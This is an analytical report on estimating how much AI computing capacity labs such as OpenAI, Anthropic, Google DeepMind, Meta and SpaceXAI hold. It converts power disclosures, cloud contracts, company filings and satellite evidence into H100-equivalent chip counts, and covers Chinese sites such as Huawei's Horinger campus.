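The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 2.3. (A "GB200" here is a single processor. Epoch finds that trade sources who write of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean the same.)

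SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing provides a check on Epoch AI's estimates of watts per chip. The filing, quoted in Epoch's *Colossus 2* (2026), describes the first cluster at Musk's second Memphis site as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". That is 1,909 watts per chip, 4% above Epoch's figure. A second cluster of 110,000 newer GB300 processors needs 220 MW, or 2,000 watts per chip, against Epoch's 1,944. The check is a little circular, since SpaceX didn't define "compute power" and Epoch concluded from these same numbers that it meant server power. If it meant all IT power, Epoch's figure for the GB200 would be about 9% too high, which is still a small error for this kind of estimate.

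An outsider who doesn't know the chip type can guess it from the date, since a cloud company mostly installs what Nvidia has recently sold. The guess depends on the delay between sale and use, which Epoch assumes is between half a quarter and two quarters, with a middle value of one quarter. Epoch says that detailed evidence is lacking. The cloud company CoreWeave once took about three months to install its hardware and later cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months.

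The delay matters even more for analysts who start from chip sales instead of power. Epoch estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 but had only 3.4 million running.

Power figures also understate growth in computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

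### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has disclosed year-end total capacity of 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 2025 figure into 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

1. **Power.** OpenAI didn't say whether it meant IT or facility power. Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that it meant IT power, partly because the alternative would give a surprisingly low result of just over 1 million H100e. After small allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own total, the central estimate is 1,950 MW.
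2. **Chip mix.** OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years. Epoch therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales, shifted by the delay. By the end of 2025 that gives about 1.48 chips of the Hopper generation, such as the H100, for each Blackwell chip, such as the GB200.
3. **Number of chips.** In that mix, the average chip needs about 1,710 watts with overhead. Dividing 1,950 MW by 1,710 watts gives 1.14 million chips, about 680,000 Hopper and 460,000 Blackwell.
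4. **H100-equivalents.** A Hopper chip counts as 1 and a Blackwell chip as 2.53, so the total is about 1.84 million H100e.

This shortcut's result is 6% above Epoch's median, probably because it leaves out OpenAI's older A100 chips, which do less computing per watt. Epoch's model draws each input from a range of plausible values and repeats the calculation many times to get the interval.

Rounding hardly affects the result, since 50 MW is less than 3% of the total. The IT overhead matters more, because Epoch allows it to range from 1.00 to 1.35. The delay can change the estimate by about 16% in either direction, since a longer delay leaves OpenAI with fewer Blackwell chips. The small chance that OpenAI meant facility power lowers the bottom of the interval. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending is 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate based on power.

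Epoch thinks the total probably leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, and that including them could raise the total by up to a quarter.

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold over the two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100e to 1.7 million. A competitor who tracked only gigawatts would have underestimated that growth by almost half.

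### A rival's estimate of Anthropic

Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure for 2025, but OpenAI estimated one in an April 2026 memo to its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW for 2025, 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Quartz (2026) reported that the memo was meant to persuade investors that OpenAI had a lasting lead while both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI therefore had a reason to underestimate Anthropic's capacity.

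Epoch still uses the number, but widens the margin of error around its central estimate of about 1.4 GW to 1.0–1.9 GW. This range also covers most of the risk that OpenAI meant facility power. Anthropic uses a more varied mix of chips than OpenAI. Epoch assumes that about 52% of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

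The chip mix has little effect on the estimate. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1.4 GW power figure.

Epoch checks the result against Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centres for Anthropic. It estimates that the main campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. At 871 watts per chip, they would need about 610 MW. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 more H100e and probably also serves Anthropic. The two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e from Amazon, which fits a total of over a million once its Nvidia and Google chips are included. But Epoch has no similar count for the Nvidia and Google chips, so Rainier supports a total of at least half a million H100e more strongly than it supports 1.2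 million.

Amazon said it had deployed a total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Anthropic said in April it was using more than a million. A million chips would need about 0.9 GW, somewhat more than the 0.7 GW estimated for Trainium2 at the end of 2025 in Epoch's model. The difference is plausible given how quickly Amazon was adding capacity.

The memo's estimate that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power in 2025 is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's reported cloud bill for that year, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. Later evidence fits the memo better. 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it expected more than 3.5 GW by the end of the year and aimed to double that in 2027. Both figures fall within or very near OpenAI's ranges. That doesn't prove the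 estimate for 2025, but it makes it less likely that OpenAI was deliberately guessing low.

### Who uses a site, and can several sites train one model?

Satellite images do not show who is renting the chips. Epoch AI labels its guesses about owners and users "speculative" when it lacks good evidence. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, uses the label for Google DeepMind, the possible user of a site that Google owns. In October 2026, Epoch changed the listed owner of the chips at one Chinese site from the data centre company VNET to ByteDance, and labelled that "speculative" too.

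A data centre's users can also change. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, from its competitor SpaceX. Epoch AI's table of record-sized data centres now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 next to dates in 2024 and 2025, when xAI was training its own models there. A careless reader could credit the chips to the wrong lab for almost two years. The capacity of Colossus 2 is even harder to divide between companies, because Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use it.

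Knowing that a large company owns a set of chips doesn't establish how many of them its AI lab uses. Epoch's best guess is that Google DeepMind used 46% of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025, but the share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. This uncertainty is the main reason Epoch's estimate for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, a much wider range than for OpenAI.

A lab can train one model across several sites, so its largest training run can exceed the capacity of its largest site. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a complete copy of the model on different text, and the sites regularly average their adjustments to it. If the model has 1 trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, each site has to send at least 2 terabytes per exchange, which takes at least 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. This slows training only slightly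 if the sites exchange adjustments every 30 seconds, but severely if they do so every two seconds.

There is little public evidence of which labs train a single model across several data centres. OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* quotes SemiAnalysis as calling Colossus 1 the largest single working cluster but singling out Google as a "master of multi-datacenter-training". Anthropic has written that training a single frontier model will soon require gigawatts of power. The largest campuses had only about 1 GW of IT power in the autumn of 2026, so a training run of several gigawatts would need either much bigger sites or several sites combined.

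A training run can also be much smaller than the cluster a company announces. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train its leading models, but the largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

### Chinese capacity

Published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The largest tenant does not file American-style annual accounts, several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Everlyn and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 facilities and estimated total capacity at over 24 GW. That figure covers data centres in general, so it can't be converted into a number of AI chips.

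Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites with a full published calculation. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, started with three zones of nearly identical buildings and excluded one whose buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with dense cooling and an estimated 286 MW of IT power.

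Not all of that capacity was in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies it by 76%, the reported share of server racks in the area that are occupied, to get about 216 MW. Excluding one of the four buildings, which was not yet running in November, reduces the total to 170 MW. The evidence that the other three were running came from small details in satellite images. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, and one image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower.

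Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay, to estimate how many chips of each type were in the buildings. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, compared with less than twice for OpenAI.

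Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Cottier and Bye, but 18% of the power that Epoch estimated for Colossus 2 in August. Horinger's Huawei chips do much less computing per watt than the chips in Colossus 2. Converting Horinger's 170 MW at Colossus 2's rate would therefore give about 200,000 H100e, which is two and a half times too high.

An estimate of a site's computing capacity can be wrong even when the power figure is right, if it assumes the wrong chips. On 6 November 2026 Epoch cut its figure for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had assumed that the site held only 910C chips, and now thinks the site has a mixture, including 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market.

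Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, where outsiders may be able to measure the site but not identify the tenant. Epoch's database includes two sites in Johor, Malaysia, whose cooling equipment would look the same from above whether the customer was Chinese or American. An estimate of a Chinese lab's capacity based only on sites in China could therefore be much too low.

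The announced purpose of some of the largest Chinese projects matters as much as their size. TechNode (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

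## What do cloud contracts and company accounts show?

When a lab hasn't disclosed its power capacity, outsiders can look at its spending instead. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, signing contracts for future capacity and paying bills for what they use now. The publicized contracts often total more than $100 billion, but the bills are much better evidence of how many chips a lab has today. To convert a bill into a number of chips, an analyst needs a rental price, and the wrong one can make the estimate three times too high.

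### What is in a headline deal?

Companies usually announce a cloud deal as a total, in dollars or gigawatts, over a number of years. An analyst also needs to know whether the total is a minimum or a maximum, when delivery starts and whether either side can leave early. Anthropic disclosed many of these terms in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October to list its shares and amended a week later. The table combines terms collected in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) with the amended Google figure from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

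| Supplier | Amount | Period | Type of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Minimum |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Minimum |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Minimum |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Maximum, cancellable from early 2027 |
| Several suppliers of Google's TPU chips | $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic's estimate |

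Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) puts the price of the Amazon deal at more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 GW. The S-1 gives a minimum of $110 billion, or $11 billion a year over ten years. At prices that Epoch AI takes from an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey, renting 1 GW of Nvidia chips cost about $8 billion a year for H100s and $14 billion for GB200s, so the minimum would pay for roughly 1 GW. Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper, but they would have to rent for less than a third of the H100 price for the minimum to cover 5 GW throughout the decade. Only about a fifth of the 5 GW was due by the end of 2026.

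The size of Anthropic's deals with Google is harder to determine. Zinner's newsletter had earlier cited a press report of $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. The October S-1 gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over just over seven years, or about $16 billion a year. Zinner could not tell whether the two figures cover the same agreements. The separate commitment to buy TPU capacity is worth more than either minimum, but it provides no chips before 2028.

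SpaceX's capacity arrives much sooner but is easier to lose. Anthropic expects to have all of it by December 2026, when its payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month. The initial periods of the agreements end in January and March 2027, and either company can then cancel on 90 days' notice. If both agreements ended as early as possible, Anthropic would pay the full rate for at most seven months, or about $22 billion, plus whatever it had paid before December. The headline figure is $120.5 billion.

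Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, but it pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If it paid evenly over ten years for Amazon and about seven for each of the others, the bill would be about $34 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5 billion on short-term commitments. Its longer contracts with all suppliers therefore cost about $5 billion that quarter, a rate of $20 billion a year. Most of the capacity in the three big contracts has probably yet to arrive.

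A cloud company reports such contracts as backlog, the value of what it has agreed to supply but not yet delivered. Backlog combines many customers and years, so it is weaker evidence of what any one lab can use now than a contract is. Even a firm contract doesn't guarantee payment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed obligations with its customers' freedom to leave at any time.

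### Why do totals of the commitments disagree?

Four totals for Anthropic appeared within two months in 2026:

| Date | Source | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| September | Parekh, citing The Information | $517 billion |
| 26 October | Forlini | $542–567 billion |
| 28 October | Mowshowitz | About $800 billion |
| 2 November | Amended S-1 | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic signed some new contracts in that time, but the totals also count different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes the $125–150 billion for TPU capacity, which Anthropic leaves out of its own table of contractual commitments. The largest total covers leases as well as purchases, including some that Anthropic signed after the end of September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a rough figure.

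Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares Anthropic's $517 billion in contracts with OpenAI's $750 billion. Anthropic's total is 69% of OpenAI's, but this ratio doesn't measure their relative computing capacity, because the contracts start at different times and last for different numbers of years. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would need about 22 years to spend $895.4 billion.

### What can suppliers' accounts add?

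A supplier's accounts sometimes show how much of a contract is active. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion by the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $2 billion. Two customers provided 45% and 20% of it, and no other provided more than 10%. Epoch AI thinks the top two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta can therefore have paid at most $200 million in the quarter, or $800 million a year, so at most about a third of its deal was active.

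The same accounts suggest that OpenAI paid CoreWeave about $400 million that quarter, or $1.6 billion a year. OpenAI signed $22 billion of contracts with CoreWeave in 2025. If those contracts last five years, which SemiAnalysis describes as typical, the full rate would be about $4.4 billion a year. A little over a third of that was active in OpenAI's case too.

Details of a single lab's deals can be scattered across many companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces several of Anthropic's:

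- SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.
- TeraWulf, a data centre company, reported a 20-year lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.
- A financing company bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, which Cape Fear Advisors pieced together from four other companies' filings.
- CoreWeave announced a deal reported at $6.8 billion in a press release, but none of its filings with the US securities regulator mention it.

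TeraWulf's filing gives an amount of power, SpaceX's gives a monthly payment, and the financing company's debt gives the approximate cost of some hardware. An analyst can't add these up without converting them, and some may describe different parts of the same project. The Kentucky lease, for instance, provides a building and electricity, while the chips could come from a separate contract.

Chip makers' accounts contain weaker clues. In its annual report for the year ending January 2026, Nvidia said that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself with that phrase. Companies often disclose customers that provide more than 10% of revenue, but Nvidia didn't say whether this one did. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, 1.74 million H100e, is about 13% of the more than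 13 million it thinks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. A share above 10% is therefore plausible, although the 13% is based on chips sold over several years rather than one year's revenue.

### From a bill to a number of chips

Once an analyst knows a lab's rate of spending, the conversion is a division:

number of chips (H100e) = spending per year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI uses this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024 because nobody has published a power figure for that date. It starts from a report by the news site The Information that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch allows for an error of about 20% either way in each figure.

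Neither total is the rate on 31 December 2024. Spending was growing so fast that the 2024 total is too low and the 2025 total is far too high. Epoch therefore fits a curve through both years. If spending grew exponentially throughout 2025, then:

rate at the start of 2025 = 2025 spending × g ÷ (e^g − 1)

Here g is the natural logarithm of the growth over the year. Spending rose 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, so g is about 1.0 and the starting rate is about $4.0 billion a year. Epoch suspects that growth was concentrated later in 2025, so it raises g by 16% in its central case, with a range from 10% lower to 50% higher. For the same annual total, steeper growth implies a lower starting rate, about $3.6 billion a year. Epoch's published median is $3.58 billion.

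The price also takes some judgement. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. On the other hand, its computing bill may include extras besides chip time, which would raise the effective price. Epoch settles on $1.95 per H100e-hour, with a range of $1.50 to $2.50:

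$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters.

| Assumption | H100e at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Epoch's central estimate | 209,000 |
| $1.50 per H100e-hour | 272,000 |
| $2.50 per H100e-hour | 163,000 |
| Steady growth, giving $4.0 billion a year | 234,000 |
| The 2024 total, $2.5 billion, as the rate | 146,000 |
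| The 2025 total, $6.8 billion, as the rate | 398,000 |

Dividing the 2025 bill by the price would give almost twice Epoch's figure for the start of that year. When a company is growing this fast, using the wrong date can distort the estimate more than using the wrong price.

The spending figures also have weaknesses. Epoch AI's data on AI companies' expenses gives a total of $6.8 billion for 2025, made up of $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch calculated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went on inference. The revenue figure came from "optimistic" projections in December 2025, and Epoch calls the result somewhat speculative.

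Epoch cited a later press report that Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. That figure was fairly accurate. According to Forlini, the S-1 puts the cost at $5.6 billion, about 7% less.

### Do spending and power give the same answer for OpenAI?

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power it uses, and the press has reported its cloud spending as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI could therefore estimate the number of chips OpenAI uses both from its power and from its spending.

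| | From power (H100e) | From spending (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, which is good evidence for both because one starts from power and the other from spending. For 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher, but its interval covers nearly all of the power estimate's interval.

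The gap between the two methods matters more for estimates of growth. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold during 2025 according to the power estimates but 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates. A competitor who used the spending estimate for the first date and the power estimate for the second would calculate 3.4-fold growth, and would mistake part of the difference between the methods for slower growth.

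OpenAI may have paid unusually high prices in 2024. If its spending grew steadily, it would have been spending about $10.2 billion a year by the end of 2024. With only 384,000 H100e, it would have paid about $3.03 per H100e-hour, well above the going rate for an H100. Older A100 chips could explain some of the difference, because they provide much less computing per hour of rental. OpenAI's spending could also have risen more steeply during 2025 than the annual totals suggest, which would mean its spending rate at the end of 2024 was lower.

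Epoch relies on the power figures because OpenAI itself disclosed them for specific dates. The spending method requires more assumptions to turn an annual total into a rate on a single day.

### Is Anthropic 42% or 75% of OpenAI's size?

Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Its year-end power capacity was about 75% of OpenAI's, according to figures in OpenAI's memo, or 68% after converting power to H100 equivalents.

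Timing explains some of the difference. A bill covers the whole year, and Anthropic was further behind when the year began, with 209,000 H100e against OpenAI's 384,000. If each company grew at a steady rate from there to Epoch's year-end estimate, Anthropic averaged about 564,000 H100e during 2025 and OpenAI about 897,000. The ratio is then 63%, still well above 42%.

These averages match the bills only if Anthropic paid about $1.38 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $2.07. Anthropic could plausibly have paid a third less, because Amazon and Google design their own chips and don't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. The $1.38 rate is also within the $1.30–1.60 range of the August 2025 survey. Alternatively, Anthropic may have added many of its chips late in the year and paid for them for only a few months. Epoch AI mentions both possibilities, along with differences in accounting.

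OpenAI may also have overestimated Anthropic, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's price and grown steadily, its bill would imply a fleet of only about 610,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Amazon's two sites for Anthropic had an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 of those, which would leave few or none for the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rents. So Anthropic's computing was cheaper or much of it arrived late, and probably both.

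The power ratio is the better guide to what the two companies could train at the start of 2026, while the spending ratio is closer to how much they could train during 2025.

### Who pays when another cloud sells the model?

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Anthropic's bills include the computing for these sales, but OpenAI's do not. Anthropic pays for the chips, counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share as revenue, and Microsoft paid for the chips. OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's sales of its models when the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

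Epoch AI estimates that sales through other clouds used about 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid the clouds $360 million as their share of revenue, about half of its gross margin on those sales. If that margin was 40–80%, the clouds received 20–40% of the revenue, and total sales through them were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch uses roughly $1 billion. However, its own data on company expenses gives Anthropic an overall gross margin of 40% for 2025. If the same margin applied to the cloud sales, they would have totaled about $1.8 billion and used about 16% of Anthropic's computing.

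Accounting for the two companies in the same way would widen the gap in their spending. Taking 10% off Anthropic's bill lowers it from 42% to about 38% of OpenAI's. Adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total instead could raise that total by up to a quarter, leaving Anthropic's at about a third of it. The accounting difference therefore can't explain why Anthropic looks smaller by spending than by power.

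The effect on revenue is larger. OpenAI estimated that its own accounting rules would have cut Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion. An analyst who uses revenue to guess how many chips a lab needs for inference has to apply the same rules to both companies.

### What did Anthropic's money buy in 2026?

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. This spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to You's calculations. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 total.

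Forecasts of Anthropic's spending went out of date within months. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, April 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year. Subtracting Brockman's $50 billion figure for OpenAI leaves about $15 billion for Anthropic. By the end of September, Anthropic had already spent about $19 billion.

Anthropic got fewer chips for the extra money than it would have on earlier terms. In its amended S-1, the company attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to the $5 billion of short-term compute and to charitable donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

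Anthropic didn't say how much more, but another customer's deal gives an idea. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI assumes they are Blackwell chips, which would be about 280,000 H100e. The price is then about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the $1.34 that Epoch uses for long contracts at the end of 2025. Applying the older price to Google's payments would overestimate the number of chips by the same factor.

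Anthropic's first SpaceX agreement looks similar. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts it at $1.25 billion a month for more than 300 MW. If that paid only for Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, the price would be $6.10 per H100e-hour. But Epoch notes that the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. At Google's price of $4.50, the same payment would rent about 380,000 H100e, enough for all of Colossus 1 and another 100,000 H100e in Colossus 2.

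Anthropic expects to be paying SpaceX $3.1 billion a month by December. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would be enough to rent 3.2 million H100e, more than SpaceX is likely to have. Epoch forecasts that Colossus 2 will have about 1.8 million in early 2027, in addition to the 280,000 at Colossus 1. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, the same payment would be enough to rent about 940,000, which is a large but possible share of SpaceX's chips.

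The choice of price also affects estimates of Anthropic's total capacity. Nearly $10 billion a quarter is close to $40 billion a year, which would pay for 3.4 million H100e if all of it were rented at $1.34 an hour. If the short-term half cost $4.50 an hour instead, the total would fall to about 2.2 million, with about 500,000 from the short-term half. The lower total fits better with Anthropic's forecast of more than 3.5 GW by the end of the year. At the efficiency of its 2025 fleet, 3.5 GW would be about 3 million H100e, and Anthropic was still adding chips after September.

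### What if the lab is part of a larger company?

Google DeepMind doesn't publish separate accounts. The nearest item in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, is "Alphabet-level activities", which cost $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet says this mainly reflects shared AI research and development, but it also includes philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. The AI spending covers staff and data as well as computing.

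The price is uncertain too, because Google doesn't rent its chips from anyone. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, and Google avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind's computing probably costs less than $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the spending on Alphabet-level activities went to computing, DeepMind would have had more than 1 million H100e for research and development alone at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks this may be too high and treats the accounts only as weak supporting evidence.

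SpaceX's accounts are also ambiguous, but this has less effect on the estimate. The company reported that two categories called "infrastructure and cloud computing" grew by about $1.8 billion in 2025, without saying how much went on rented chips. Epoch estimates that xAI had 30,000 to 120,000 H100e in rented capacity or at other sites. Since xAI had at least 554,000 H100e at its own Colossus sites, moving from the low end of that range to the high end would raise its total by only about 15%.

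## How much of a company's computing capacity goes into one model?

On the little evidence available, a large AI company puts only a few per cent of a year's computing into any one model. To estimate the figure for a particular rival, an analyst has to work out how much of the company's capacity its AI lab uses, and then how much of that goes into final training runs. Google, Meta and SpaceX publish only fragments of information about the first amount, and the best study of the second covers three companies.

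### From the parent company to the lab

Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025, for research and inference together.

| Lab | Owned by the parent (H100e) | Used by the lab (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
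| Anthropic | Rents nearly all | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | At least 0.55 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips for their own use, so the first division hardly affects them, but it matters a great deal for Google. Google owned almost three times OpenAI's capacity, but DeepMind probably used slightly less than OpenAI did. The intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their two labs used only about 15% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

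Epoch gets from Google to DeepMind by removing chips that weren't yet running, which leaves 3.42 million H100e, and then splitting the rest in two:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half still runs DeepMind's models, because Cloud offers Gemini to business customers. Epoch estimates that this work uses 35% of Cloud's chips, partly because Google seems to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic does, and Anthropic probably used fewer than a million H100 equivalents for inference. The other half of Alphabet's compute covers DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, as well as advertising, search, maps and translation. The estimate that DeepMind gets 57% of this other half is largely guesswork.

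SemiAnalysis instead estimates that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That would be 80% of the compute outside Cloud, leaving the other 20% for consumer Gemini, advertising and all other products. Epoch AI notes that the two estimates are hard to reconcile. It is also unclear whether Alphabet's "half" refers to money, electricity or operations.

Meta's chips also run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes these systems. The AI lab could still have received more than half of the AI chips, because core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. For example, if AI took 70% of capital spending and core business took 51%, recommender systems could have accounted for as little as 30% of the AI spending.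 Epoch estimates the lab's share at 52%, with an interval of 33% to 81%, and calls its reasoning "pretty rough". It then adds about 91,000 H100e for chips that Meta rented from other clouds.

SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI, used almost all of the company's computing capacity in 2025, but in 2026 SpaceX began renting chips to competitors. By the middle of the year, its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e, but Anthropic had taken over Colossus 1, which left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Epoch forecasts about 2.1 million for the two sites in early 2027, but SpaceXAI won't get all of that growth because SpaceX has also agreed to rent chips to Google and the start-up Reflection AI.

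### What else does a lab do with its chips?

A lab's largest choice is how to divide its chips between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Anthropic's reported spending for 2025 was about 60% R&D and 40% inference. Smaller developers with fewer customers spend a larger share on R&D. Epoch AI calculates that R&D made up 79% of combined R&D and inference spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed their shares in January 2026.

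The share can also change quickly. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on R&D in 2024 but about half in 2025. Its total compute spending grew 2.4-fold, while the R&D portion grew about 1.6-fold, from $5 billion to roughly $8 billion. An analyst who assumed that R&D spending had grown as fast as the total would have overestimated it by about half.

R&D covers much more than training the models that a company releases. Labs also try out ideas on small models before using them in a large one, generate synthetic text to train on, run tests, train some models that they never release, and run AI agents that do research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projected that by 2027 the leading lab would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and 5–10% for running AI researchers. That leaves around 20% each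 for training runs and customers.

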